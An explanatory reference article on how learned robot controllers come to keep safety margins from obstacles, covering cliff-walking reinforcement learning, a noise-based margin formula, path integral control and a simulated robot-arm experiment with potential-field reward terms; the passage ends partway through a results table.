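# How learned controllers keep safety margins they were never told to keep

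## What a safety margin is and where a learned controller can get one

In robotics, a safety margin is the distance a controller keeps from a hazard beyond what it needs to avoid contact. Engineers have long written such distances into a machine's software, for instance by having a mobile robot treat every wall as 20 cm thicker than it is. With a learned controller, a training procedure adjusts the parameters through trial and error or fits them to recordings of people, so nobody has to write a rule about distance. Some learned controllers keep a margin anyway, while others trained in much the same way pass very close to hazards. The difference usually comes from what the controller encountered during training, which also determines whether the margin is still the right size when the machine works somewhere else.

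### Clearance and margin

A robot's clearance is the distance between its body and the nearest hazard at a given moment. Suppose a round office delivery robot, 50 cm across, has to pass the corner of a table. When its centre is 40 cm from the corner, its clearance is 40 − 25 = 15 cm. If its centre were 23 cm from the corner, its clearance would be −2 cm, meaning that the robot and table overlap by 2 cm. A real robot would have hit the table by then, but a simulator can record the overlap. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, computes the clearance between the tip of a robot arm and a pillar in the same way, as the horizontal distance to the pillar's centre minus the pillar's radius. This is easy for round shapes, but *Learning Safety for Obstacle Avoidance via Control Barrier Functions* (2025), which treats collision avoidance as keeping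 the clearance from going below zero, points out that robots and obstacles with complicated shapes generally have no such formula.

Clearance is a robot's distance from an obstacle at a given moment. A safety margin is a controller's tendency to keep more clearance than the fastest route requires. A robot that crosses an empty hall three metres from the nearest table has a large clearance, but this is no evidence of a margin, because the shortest route ran there anyway. The evidence comes from places like the table corner, where the robot stays further out on run after run even though going closer would save time.

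### Policies, rewards and demonstrations

The learned controller in such a robot is called a policy. It is a function, usually a neural network, that maps observations to control actions, and its parameters are set by training. The delivery robot's observations might be camera images and wheel speeds, and its actions a forward speed and a turning rate. The network need not contain an entry for "distance from tables". If the policy has a margin, it is spread over the parameters, so the practical way to find it is to watch where the robot goes.

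Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeated cycle in which the policy picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a single number, the reward. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. Nobody labels an action as correct. Since a reward may arrive long after the action that led to it, many algorithms also estimate the value of each state, meaning the total reward to expect from there onward. A spot 1 cm from the table corner carries no penalty in its immediate reward, yet it has a low value if collisions often follow from it.

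Safety is usually added to the reward as a collision penalty, a negative reward given only on contact. Suppose that the delivery robot gets −1 for every time step, +50 for delivering the parcel and −100 for touching the table, with no discounting. A path that passes the corner at 1 cm takes 40 steps and earns 10 points. A path that passes at 20 cm takes 42 steps and earns 8. Cutting the corner and hitting it takes 39 steps and earns −89. The 1 cm path scores best because the penalty is zero at 1 cm, just as it is at 1 m. Hao describes such a reward as flat with respect to clearance and concludes that if every step is penalized, the highest-scoring policy should leave no clearance at all, or even enter the obstacle wherever the penalty for contact is smaller than the penalty for the extra steps needed to avoid it. If the collision penalty in the example were half a point, hitting the table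 would score best, at 10.5. These totals assume that the robot always ends up exactly where the policy steers it, and they change if it sometimes doesn't.

Imitation learning doesn't need to be given a reward. Someone steers the robot through the office while a recorder stores pairs of observation and action, and training fits the policy to those pairs. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, reduces the difference between the policy's actions and the person's across all the recordings. Inverse reinforcement learning is less direct. It first looks for a reward function that would explain the person's choices, then trains a policy on it. Gammelli and colleagues call finding the reward function an ill-posed problem because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. With either method, the policy can learn how far the person stayed from obstacles as well as which routes they took. It also learns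 the person's faults, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) warns that even a perfect imitation of imperfect demonstrations can perform badly. Recordings of successful trips contain no collisions, so they give the policy no examples of what to avoid. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) therefore adds recordings of collisions and uses them to lower the estimated value of dangerous situations, not as actions to copy.

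### Where a distance requirement can stand

Suppose the office manager wants the robot to stay 20 cm away from tables. That requirement can appear in training, in the software that runs while the robot drives, or in neither.

A designer who penalises only contact with the hazard, or only trains the controller to copy human behaviour, does not specify a safety margin. If the controller keeps one anyway, it is an implicit margin, meaning that it results from training although no reward term, constraint or run-time rule is based on distance from the hazard. An implicit margin can have several sources.

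- Uncertainty during training can produce one: if the wheels sometimes slip, paths close to the corner sometimes end in a collision, and paths further out earn more on average.
- Demonstrators can supply one through their habits, since a policy fitted to people who walk wide around furniture will tend to go wide as well.
- Other agents can force one, because a neighbour that may swerve makes the space beside it risky.

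The requirement is part of training if the designer writes it into what the algorithm optimizes. This explicit clearance criterion can be a reward term, such as a penalty that begins at 20 cm from the table and grows as the robot gets closer. It can also be a constraint. In constrained training, the algorithm maximizes the task reward subject to a separate limit on a safety cost. Hao notes that this cost typically indicates whether a collision occurred, and that the constraint covers clearance only if someone designs the cost to include it. A limit on the expected number of collisions, however strict, therefore doesn't require the robot to keep any distance, and a margin that develops under it is still implicit.

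The criterion applies only during training. The robot that drives through the office carries just the trained parameters, which give it a tendency to keep its distance, but no part of it compares the current clearance with 20 cm. According to *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026), the guarantees of training-time methods in general hold over the distribution of situations and do not ensure that the policy respects the constraint in every state once it is in use.

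At run time, a safety filter can enforce the requirement by checking each action the policy proposes and replacing any it classifies as unsafe with a safe one. The 20 cm is a setting in the filter, so an engineer can change it to 30 cm without retraining anything. But the filter needs the table's position while the robot is driving, or a model from which to compute it. With a reward term, only the simulator needs the table's position, and it influences the policy through the reward. Hao relies on this difference. When the robot cannot observe an obstacle, most run-time safeguards lack the information their rules depend on, but a cost or reward can still shape the policy beforehand.

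A project can use more than one of these places. *CBF-RL* (2025) trains policies with a safety filter and a matching change to the reward, then runs some of them with the filter and some without. For the policies that run without it, the filter was a training-time criterion, even though its mathematics is the same.

People often use "implicit" loosely for both situations in which nothing checks distance at run time. This is understandable, since neither finished system contains an explicit distance rule. But in one, a designer chose 20 cm and wrote it into the reward. In the other, nobody chose a distance, so only the second situation shows that a margin can arise without being asked for. The eight cases below are sorted by where the distance requirement was specified, if anywhere, and "implicit" is used only for those where it was specified nowhere.

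### When training and use differ

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of training and those of use. Sometimes it arises naturally. Suppose the delivery robot has learned to pass tables at a distance of 6 cm, which was enough for every parcel it carried in training, and then gets a parcel that sticks out 9 cm on each side. If the policy's observations do not include the parcel's size, the robot takes the same path as before and the parcel hits the table, because it sticks out 3 cm farther than the gap allows.

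The policy can also cause the shift itself. Small errors in its actions lead to situations slightly unlike the recorded ones, where it makes larger errors that take it further from the recordings. Gammelli and colleagues call this covariate shift and treat it as the main obstacle to trusting a policy trained by behaviour cloning. For the same reason, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, a low imitation error does not guarantee success in use, which depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations the robot meets. Margins copied from people have a particular weakness here, because the careful habit that supplies the margin also keeps near misses out of the data. If the demonstrator always passed tables at 30 cm, a policy that drifts to 5 cm has no recorded example of steering back out.

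A margin can also be too large. Suppose the simulated floor was slippery and the robot, which is 50 cm wide, learned to stay 30 cm away from everything. In an office where the carpet gives good grip, it could safely pass through a 90 cm gap between two desks with 20 cm on either side. But the learned habit sends it the long way round, or leaves it standing in front of the gap until time runs out. A common remedy, domain randomization, varies the simulator's physical parameters during training so that the policy works across all of them, but a policy that has to cope with the worst floor may be overcautious on an ordinary one.

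The right distance may vary even within a single building. Hu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Adaptive Safety Margins for Visual Navigation*, argue that the clearance a robot needs depends on the clutter around it, how sharply it has to turn and how reliable its cameras are at that moment. By their account, a fixed threshold causes detours and timeouts in open areas and risky shortcuts in dense clutter, where a biased distance estimate can make a tight path look acceptable. The right distance also depends on the kind of obstacle. Bae, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation*, argue that a household robot should keep further from a child than from a trash bin, and that equal caution toward everything needlessly reduces efficiency.

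### How to measure a margin

The cases below use several measures. The collision rate is the share of runs with at least one contact. The minimum clearance is the smallest clearance at any moment in a run. Task success is the share of runs in which the robot reaches its goal. Time or path length shows how much caution slows the robot or lengthens its route, and is easiest to read as a ratio. For example, a robot that drives 5.5 m between two points 5 m apart has made a 10% detour. Some studies combine task success and path length into one score, success weighted by path length, in which a successful run counts for less the further its route exceeds the shortest one.

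A robot that clips the table but still delivers the parcel counts as a task success. Bae and colleagues therefore also measure collision-free success, the share of runs that reach the goal without touching anything, which Hao calls the safe success rate. The two rates are the same only where the rules end a run at first contact and count it as a failure. Collision-free success doesn't distinguish a robot that often hits things from one that often fails to arrive. Suppose two robots each attempt 100 deliveries. One delivers 90 parcels and the other 65, and each makes 63 of its deliveries without contact. Both have a collision-free success rate of 63%, although the first hits something on 30% of its successful trips and the second mostly just fails to arrive. Dividing collision-free success by task success gives 70% for the first and 97% for the second, and Bae and colleagues use this ratio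 as their main measure of task-level safety. A low collision rate can mislead in the opposite way, because a robot that never leaves its charging station has no collisions.

None of these counts shows the margin, because a pass at 1 cm and a pass at 30 cm are both recorded as collision-free. The minimum clearance does, but its average depends on which runs are included. If only collision-free runs are included, the average cannot be negative, however often the robot hits the table in other runs. Minimum clearance also doesn't account for how fast the robot passes the corner, so Bae and colleagues also divide speed by distance at each moment near the obstacle. At 20 cm, half a metre per second gives 2.5 per second, and one metre per second gives 5.

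## An agent that learns to walk away from a cliff edge

In cliff walking, a standard teaching example in reinforcement learning, a safety margin appears and then disappears. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) takes the example from Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a grid with 4 rows and 12 columns and has to reach the bottom-right corner. The ten squares between those corners are the cliff. The reward does not depend on the agent's distance from the cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each move up, down, left or right, but a move into the cliff loses it 100 points and puts it back at the start.

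The shortest route takes 13 moves: up one square, right along the edge for eleven and down into the goal. The route one row higher takes 15 moves, and the route along the top row takes 17. Every move works as intended, but the agent does not always choose the move it rates highest. It has to try actions to find out what they are worth, so with probability ε, here 0.1, it picks one of the four moves at random. This is called ε-greedy exploration.

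### Two update rules

Two algorithms solve this task differently. Both keep a table of action values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the total reward from taking action a in square s and carrying on from there. After every move, from square S by action A to square S′ with reward R, they shift one entry of the table towards a new estimate. Q-learning uses the rule

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α[R + γ maxₐ Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)]

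and SARSA, named after the sequence S, A, R, S′, A′, uses

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α[R + γ Q(S′, A′) − Q(S, A)].

The step size α sets how far the entry moves, and the discount factor γ is 1 in this task. The rules differ only in the value they use for the next square. Q-learning uses the value of the best action there, while SARSA uses the value of A′, the action the agent chooses next, even if it chooses at random.

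Suppose the agent steps onto an edge square five moves from the goal, and the table already holds the correct values for an agent that makes no random moves. Going right is worth −5, going up or left −7, and going down −113 (the fall plus a fresh 13-move walk). Q-learning values the square at −5. SARSA's value depends on which move the agent draws next, but averages 0.925 × (−5) + 0.05 × (−7) + 0.025 × (−113) = −7.8. Almost all of the 2.8-point difference comes from the 1-in-40 chance of stepping down. Because each edge square's value is used to update the one before it, the differences add up along the row.

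Q-learning therefore learns what each route would be worth if all later moves were deliberate, so it rates the route along the edge highest. SARSA learns what each route is worth to an agent that keeps making random moves. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the two methods converge to different values, with SARSA reaching those of the ε-greedy policy instead of the optimal ones when ε is held fixed. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) shows the two routes at a higher setting, ε = 0.3, where Q-learning's route runs directly above the cliff and SARSA's route runs some way off.

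### What the edge costs

A random choice picks each of the four directions equally often, so each wrong move has a probability of 0.1 / 4 = 0.025. The 13-move route has eleven squares where one wrong move causes a fall. Ten are the squares above the cliff, and the other is the start, where a step to the right goes over. The chance of at least one fall is therefore 1 − 0.975¹¹, or about 24%. This is slightly approximate because a random step up or back changes how many risky squares the agent visits. Since a fallen agent has to start again, the edge route averages about a third of a fall per completed walk, which loses the agent about 32 points.

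One row further up, a fall takes two wrong moves in quick succession, so the ten squares above the cliff contribute only about 0.6% between them. The start square contributes 2.5% on every route, which brings the total to about 3%. This route takes two extra moves and reduces expected falls by well over 20 points. The top row takes two more moves and removes less than one further point, so the two upper routes score nearly alike, and a learner whose estimates still fluctuate can settle on either.

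*Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited* (Shani, Efroni and Mannor, 2018) gives this awareness of exploration as the main reason SARSA outperforms Q-learning during training. SARSA's margin is implicit and comes from uncertainty about the agent's own next move.

### When the random actions stop

By the same arithmetic, the margin disappears when ε is small enough. Walking along the ten edge squares loses about 10 × (ε/4) × 100 = 250ε points per walk, and avoiding them loses 2, so the edge becomes the better route for SARSA as well once ε falls below about 0.8%. The margin can't shrink gradually on a grid, so the agent moves from the second row to the edge all at once. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* states more generally that SARSA converges to the optimal values, the same ones that Q-learning finds, if exploration fades to zero while the agent still tries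 every action in every state infinitely often. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* compared a constant ε of 0.1 with one that shrinks as the agent revisits a square, on a slightly smaller map. Returns were higher with the shrinking ε for every algorithm tested.

Phasing out random actions during training is different from switching them off afterwards. If SARSA trains at ε = 0.1 throughout and an engineer then sets ε to zero and stops the updates, the table still holds the old values, so the agent keeps to the longer route. It never falls, but it takes two or four extra moves to guard against random actions it no longer takes. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) notes that people may lower ε after the learning phase but often keep it fixed. Shani and colleagues prove that if a policy is the best one for a given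 rate of random actions, lowering the rate without changing the policy never reduces its expected reward. They show that this guarantee fails for Gaussian noise added to continuous actions, the usual form of exploration in robotics, where a policy tuned to the noise can do worse when the noise is reduced.

The margin doesn't depend on using SARSA either. Shani and colleagues show that finding the best policy under a fixed rate of random actions is equivalent to solving an altered task where the randomness is in the environment instead of the agent's choices. Q-learning would also keep away from the cliff in that task. A margin is therefore useful with either algorithm on a slippery path, where one step in forty goes sideways whichever action the agent chooses, and it remains useful when ε is lowered.

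### The best margin under noise

A robot can choose any clearance, not just a whole number of rows, so the trade between detour and risk becomes a small optimization problem. The calculation below is this reference's own illustration, not a published result. A robot aims to pass a hazard at clearance d. Each metre of clearance costs c points in detour, and a collision costs P points. Disturbances push the robot sideways by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and it hits the hazard if the push towards it exceeds d. The probability of this is Q(d/σ), where Q now means the upper tail of the standard normal distribution and not an action value. The expected cost is

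J(d) = c·d + P·Q(d/σ).

The first term rises steadily with distance and the second falls. At the minimum, the cost of another centimetre of detour equals the collision cost it saves, so the derivative is zero:

c = (P / (σ√(2π))) · exp(−d² / (2σ²)).

Taking logarithms and solving for d gives

d* = σ · √(2 ln(P / (cσ√(2π)))).

This holds only if P is larger than cσ√(2π). With a smaller penalty, the expected cost rises steadily from d = 0, so the agent does best with no clearance. Similarly, the delivery robot with a half-point penalty scored best by hitting the table.

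Suppose the agent loses 10 points per metre of detour and 100 for a collision, and σ is 0.1 m. Then P / (cσ√(2π)) is 39.9, the square root is 2.72, and d* is 0.27 m. The table compares this case with one where the collision penalty is ten times as large and one where the noise is doubled. The last column gives the chance of a collision if the policy keeps its learned margin but σ is 0.2 m when it is deployed.

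| σ in training | Penalty P | Margin d* | Collision chance in training | Collision chance at σ = 0.2 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 100 | 0.27 m | 0.3% | 9% |
| 0.1 m | 1,000 | 0.35 m | 0.03% | 4% |
| 0.2 m | 100 | 0.49 m | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Doubling the noise widens the margin by 80%, while a penalty ten times as large widens it by only 27%, because σ multiplies the whole formula and P is inside a logarithm under a square root. Adding disturbances in training, for example through domain randomization, is therefore a better way to widen the margin than increasing the penalty. As σ approaches zero, so does the margin, which is the continuous version of SARSA's return to the edge.

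The last column shows the effect of distribution shift. A policy that learned its 0.27 m margin under mild disturbances collides about 26 times as often when they double, and its expected loss per pass rises to 11.4 points, against 5.6 for a policy trained at the right noise level. Training with the tenfold penalty only reduces the collision rate to 4%. Overestimating the noise does less harm. A policy trained at σ = 0.2 m and used at 0.1 m loses 4.9 points per pass, nearly all from the detour, compared with 3.0 for one trained at 0.1 m. With these penalties it is therefore better to overestimate the noise than to underestimate it, unless the corridor is too narrow for a 0.49 m margin.

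With the same c and P, the margin d* grows as noise increases, peaks at about 2.4 m when σ is also 2.4 m, and then shrinks. When disturbances are that large, extra distance gives too little protection to justify keeping it.

### Kappen's spider

The formula treats each pass as a single decision followed by a single push. In a series of papers on path integral control that began in 2005, Kappen studied controllers that keep steering while noise keeps pushing them. One of these papers, *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, describes a drunken spider walking home. The spider can cross a lake by a narrow bridge or walk around it. The cost function includes steering effort and the final distance from home, and it is infinite if the spider enters the water, but it has no term that rewards keeping away from the shore.

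In the numerical example, the bridge is 0.2 units wide and takes 4 units of time to cross. The noise level ν is the variance that random swaying adds per unit of time. At ν = 0.001, an unsteered spider would sway by a standard deviation of about 0.06 over the crossing, less than the 0.1 between the middle of the bridge and its side. Kappen finds that the optimal route is then the same as it would be without noise. At ν = 0.1, the sway is about 0.63, and a spider that sets out over the bridge almost certainly drowns, so the optimal route goes round the lake. The added noise also moves the optimal starting position from the edge of the lake to a point safely away from it.

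The method is named after the way Kappen calculates the optimal cost from a sum over all possible paths. Each path is weighted by exp(−S/λ), where S is the cost of the path and λ grows with the noise. With little noise, the lowest-cost path dominates the sum. As the noise increases, neighbouring paths also count, but around a narrow bridge most of them end in the water and contribute nothing.

An infinite penalty would make d* infinite in the formula above. The spider can keep a finite distance because it can steer back each time it sways towards the water. Being able to react also changes when a controller should commit to a course. Kappen's shorter paper of the same year, *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, considers a particle that must pass through one of two small gaps, at +1 and −1. While the time left before the gaps is longer than 1/ν, the best control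 steers towards the middle, since noise may still carry the particle to either gap. After that, it is better to aim for one. For a given time left, the best behaviour therefore changes in kind at a critical noise level, as the agent's does when it switches between rows as ε passes 0.8%.

Kappen's mathematics applies only when noise and steering act in the same directions and steering is penalized less where noise is stronger. Roboticists adopted the approach anyway. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) traces model predictive path integral control, which recomputes its plan as the machine moves, back to the 2005 work. These methods calculate a good control from a model. They show that a margin can be optimal without any reward for distance, but not that a neural network trained by trial and error will find it.

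### What the formula leaves out

Real disturbances are often bounded. If a robot's wheels can never slip by more than 15 cm, a clearance just above 15 cm removes all the risk, and the 27 cm from the formula makes the robot detour 12 cm farther than it needs to. The normal distribution assigns some probability to pushes of any size, so the formula adds clearance for accidents that cannot happen.

Correlation has the opposite effect. Sixteen independent pushes of 2.5 cm typically add up to about 10 cm because many of them cancel, but sixteen from a steady crosswind add up to 40 cm. A designer who measures single pushes and assumes they are independent will set σ much too low for the crosswind. A policy that observes the drift in time can correct some of it by steering against the wind, and σ should then describe only the error that remains.

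The formula also assumes that training finds the minimum. A clearance of 0.20 m is only 1.2 points worse per pass, on average, than the optimal 0.27 m, while a single collision changes the score by 100. The learner needs hundreds of passes at each distance to tell the two apart, and if its exploration fades before then, it may settle too close. Raising the penalty gives collisions more weight but also makes the scores more erratic. In Hao's experiment with a robot arm, a collision penalty 25 to 50 times larger produced a margin in only one or two of ten training runs.

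## A robot arm among pillars it cannot see

A margin is most useful when a hazard is bigger than it was in training. Hao tested this with a simulated Franka Emika Panda, a robot arm with seven joints, which has to move its tip past two upright pillars to a goal. The policy receives no information about the pillars. Hao trained some policies with a reward term based on distance from the pillars and others without it. All the training used pillars 30 mm in radius, and Hao then tested every policy on pillars with radii of up to 55 mm.

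### The task

At every step, the policy receives nine numbers: the position and velocity of the tip and the position of the goal, each in three dimensions. It outputs a movement of up to 5 cm. An episode ends when the tip comes within 3 cm of the goal, or after 100 steps. The pillars are 21 cm tall, with centres 12.4 cm apart, and are placed so that the straight line from the start to any goal hits at least one.

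The pillars begin each episode in the same two places. Each one then drifts at random along one axis, by up to 5 mm per step and never more than 15 mm from where it began. The policy can therefore learn roughly where the pillars are, but it can't tell how wide they are or which way they have drifted.

The pillars have no solid body in the simulator, so the tip can pass through one and still reach the goal, but it receives a penalty for each step it spends inside. Hao chose this design after preliminary runs in which a collision ended the episode. In those runs, the policies without the distance term ended up colliding every time, which would have left nothing to compare.

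Each group in the main experiment has 30 policies, trained from different random seeds for 150,000 steps and tested on 50 goals at each of six radii.

### The reward, term by term

The full reward has eight terms. Distances are in metres unless marked otherwise.

| Term | Points | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Goal distance | minus the distance to the goal, each step | draws the tip to the goal |
| Arrival | +5, once | makes arriving worth a detour |
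| Progress | plus the distance gained in that step, or 0 if the tip moved away | rewards approach without punishing detours |
| Smoothness | −0.03 × (change in the size of the command)² | discourages jerky speed changes |
| Step cost | −0.05 each step | makes long routes expensive |
| Collision | −0.2 for each step inside a pillar | penalizes contact only |
| Height | −2 × (h/0.04 + (h/0.04)²), where h is the height above the pillar tops | discourages going over the top |
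| Proximity | −1.5 × Φ each step | penalizes closeness before contact |

The last term is the explicit clearance criterion. With d as the clearance from a pillar in millimetres, each pillar contributes

Φ = ((80 − max(d, 0)) / 80)²

while the tip is within 80 mm of the pillar's surface and no higher than its top, and nothing otherwise. A step at 80 mm costs nothing, a step at 40 mm costs 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375 points, and a step at the surface costs 1.5, which is seven and a half times the collision penalty.

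Roboticists call such a function an artificial potential field. In Khatib's original method, published in 1986, the goal attracts the robot, obstacles repel it, and the robot moves along the combined force. *Distance Field Driven Reinforcement Learning for Reactive and Robust Collision Avoidance* (Ikeshima, Sutjipto and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual repulsive potential at distance d from an obstacle as ½k(1/d − 1/d₀)² within an influence distance d₀, where k sets its strength. That potential grows without limit as the robot nears the surface, while Hao's levels off at 1 per pillar. Hao also uses the field only to score the policy during training, so it exerts no force on the arm.

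### Why this term changes the best path

Designers often add reward terms to speed up learning, and they usually want to do so without changing the best policy. Potential-based shaping makes this possible. The designer picks any function Ψ of the state and adds γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor. Suppose Ψ is Hao's proximity penalty, −1.5Φ, and there is no discounting. A tip that moves from open space to a point 40 mm from a pillar loses 0.375 points, then regains them when it returns to open space. The loss and gain cancel, so the shaping does not discourage paths that skim the pillar's surface.

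*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that the same cancellation happens along any path, so the shaped return over T steps equals the original return plus γᵀΨ(s_T) − Ψ(s₀). The starting state s₀ does not depend on the policy, and γᵀΨ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows if Ψ is bounded and γ is below 1. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. In a task that ends, the designer can get the same result by giving every final state a potential of zero.

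Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999. They also proved a converse, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains: among terms that depend on a single transition, only the potential-based form preserves the best policies in every task, apart from rescaling the reward. Single moves around a loop can earn shaping reward, but no policy gains by looping once the rewards are discounted and totalled. The same paper points out that this is commonly misstated as a loop earning no shaping reward.

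Under Hao's potential-field term, the policy loses points for each step near a pillar and never regains them, so a wider path can score better than a shorter one. The term is therefore not potential-based shaping, despite the similar name. Hao calls it a reward augmentation because its purpose is to change which path is best.

### What happens when the pillars grow

The table compares policies trained with the full reward to policies trained without its proximity and height terms. Each clearance is the minimum in each run, averaged across runs. Clearances above 30 mm follow from the fixed distances explained below the table.

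| Pillar radius | Safe success with the terms | Clearance with them | Safe success without them | Clearance without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mm (training) | 94.3% | 47.9 mm | 92.5% | 9.6 mm |
| 35 mm | 94.3% | 42.9 mm | 69.3% | 4.6 mm |
| 40 mm | 94.3% | 37.9 mm | 32.9% | −0.4 mm |
| 45 mm | 94.3% | 32.9 mm | 22.8% | −5.4 mm |
| 50 mm | 93.5% | 27.9 mm | 17.2% | −10.4 mm |
| 55 mm | 89.4% | 22.9 mm | 9.5% | −15.4 mm |

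The policies in both groups cannot observe the pillars, so for a given goal each follows the same path whatever the pillars' size. Clearance is the path's closest distance to a pillar's centre minus the pillar's radius, so each extra millimetre of radius removes one millimetre of clearance. The closest distance averages 77.9 mm with the full reward and 39.6 mm without the two terms. Before the pillars grow by 25 mm, the policy trained with the full reward has 47.9 mm of clearance.

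Collisions occur even when the average clearance is positive, because some policies and some goals have much less room than others. At 35 mm, the policies without the terms have a positive average clearance but collide in 30.1% of episodes. The full reward still gives collisions in 5.3% of episodes at 55 mm, where the average clearance is 22.9 mm.

A separate group kept the height term and lost only the proximity term. Its clearance was 8.4 mm and its safe success fell to 7.5% at 55 mm, so the height term did not produce the margin. No policy in any group went over the pillars. Removing the progress term instead of the proximity term made little difference, with 88.3% safe success at 55 mm.

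The 9.6 mm clearance is a small implicit margin. It may come from the pillars' drift, which has a standard deviation of about 6.5 mm after five steps, or from the random variation in the policy's actions during training. It may also be an overestimate, because the tip moves almost 5 cm between measurements (about 0.48 m in roughly ten steps) and can pass closer to a pillar than any measured point. On a straight path, if the closest measured point is 39.6 mm from a pillar's centre, the tip could actually come within about 31 mm, leaving a clearance of 1 mm. The same error could reduce the 47.9 mm clearance by only about 4 mm.

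### Making collisions more expensive

The arm loses only 0.2 points for each step inside a pillar. To test whether a heavier penalty would be enough to make it keep its distance, Hao retrained the policies without the distance terms at penalties of 5 and 10, with ten training runs each.

| Reward | Collision penalty | Clearance at 30 mm | Safe success at 40 mm | Safe success at 55 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
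| Without distance terms | 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| Without distance terms | 5 | 9.9 mm | 24.4% | 8.8% |
| Without distance terms | 10 | 17.3 mm | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| Full | 0.2 | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 89.4% |

The 25-fold penalty had almost no effect. The 50-fold penalty cut collisions at the training radius from 6.5% to 1.0%, but only two of its ten policies kept a safe success rate of at least 50% at 55 mm, compared with all 30 policies trained on the full reward. These results also rule out the simpler explanation that the full reward produces the margin just by penalizing contact more heavily. The full reward deducts 1.7 points in total for a step inside a pillar, including the proximity term. The 25-fold and 50-fold penalties deduct more, at 5 and 10 points, but don't reliably produce the margin.

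The noise formula from the cliff-edge section also predicts that the margin grows slowly as the penalty increases. Starting from that section's example, making the penalty 25 times as large would widen the margin by 37%, and making it 50 times as large would widen it by 44%. The arm's margin widened by 3% and 80%, respectively.

The agreement is loose for several reasons. The formula applies the penalty once per collision, while the experiment applies it at every step the arm spends inside a pillar. The formula also assumes that the pillars' drift is normally distributed, but the drift has a hard limit. The original penalty is so low that the arm may have started close to the point where the formula gives no margin, and there a heavier penalty can have a much larger effect than in the example. With only ten runs, the 95% confidence interval around 17.3 mm extends from about 9 to 25 mm. The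 experiment supports the general point that a heavier penalty is an unreliable way to get a margin, but it doesn't confirm the formula's numbers. Hao does not rule out that an even larger penalty would work, though it might also outweigh the reward for reaching the goal.

The proximity term also ends collisions earlier in training. With the full reward, half of the policies had stopped colliding for good by the first check, at 15,000 steps. Without the distance terms, the median time to stop was 127,500 steps, and nine of the 30 policies were still colliding when training ended.

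### Showing the pillars to the policy

The margin might be missing because the pillars were hidden. Hao therefore trained 20 policies per group with eight extra inputs giving the horizontal offset, clearance and relative height of each pillar. Without the distance terms, these policies still collided in 13.5% of episodes at a radius of 30 mm and 83.1% at 55 mm, rates not significantly different from those of policies without the extra inputs. With the terms, they never collided at radii up to 40 mm and collided in at most 1.2% of episodes at 55 mm.

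A policy that can see a pillar learns to avoid it only if doing so improves its reward. At 20 cm from the goal, the reward subtracts 0.05 points for an extra step plus 0.20 for the remaining distance, which is more than the 0.2 it subtracts for a step inside a pillar. Hao suggests that the small collision penalty explains the result but did not test this.

Two other learning algorithms, SAC and TD3, gave much the same results. Their clearances were 54.0 and 64.3 mm with the distance terms, and 7.8 and 8.3 mm without them. At 55 mm, safe success was about 85% for both algorithms with the terms, and 2.9% and 5.1% without them. But the terms made training less reliable. Two of the 20 policies for each algorithm never learned to reach most of the goals, and Hao had to retrain two other TD3 policies with more frequent updates.

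Hao also ran a classical potential-field planner, with no learning, that reads the pillars' positions and radius at every step. It never collided, and its safe success was 90% at every radius. It missed the same share of goals with the repulsion switched off, so the pillars did not cause the misses. Because it could measure the pillars, its clearance stayed near 49 mm as they grew, but its path lengthened from 1.22 m to 1.46 m, while the learned policy's path was 0.57 m at every radius. The planner is safer where reliable sensors are available, and the learned policy is more useful where they are not.

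### What the margin costs

The policies without the distance terms travel 0.48 m, so the margin lengthens the path by about 19%. Any route between the pillars would come within 62 mm of one of their centres. Since the policies with the full reward stay 77.9 mm away on average, most of their paths must go around the pair.

The policies with the terms also miss some goals. At the training radius they never collide, but 5.7% of their episodes run out of time. Most of the missed goals are at the far edge of the goal area, where these policies reach 84% of goals, compared with 98% elsewhere. The policies without the terms reach 99% in both parts. Hao did not find the cause. Because of the timeouts, the two groups have nearly the same safe success rate at 30 mm, and the 1.8-point difference is not statistically significant. An engineer who tested only at the training radius would see a longer path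 and no clear improvement in that score.

The designer can adjust the margin, but specifying the desired distance is not enough. Hao varied the safety distance and the weight of the term, and ran each setting ten times.

| Safety distance | Weight | Clearance at 30 mm | Path | Safe success at 55 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mm | 1.5 | 25.3 mm | 0.52 m | 53.2% |
| 60 mm | 1.5 | 36.8 mm | 0.53 m | 81.8% |
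| 80 mm | 1.5 | 46.5 mm | 0.58 m | 89.8% |
| 100 mm | 1.5 | 56.5 mm | 0.60 m | 84.2% |
| 80 mm | 0.75 | 25.0 mm | 0.52 m | 51.8% |
| 80 mm | 3.0 | 67.8 mm | 0.76 m | 54.4% |

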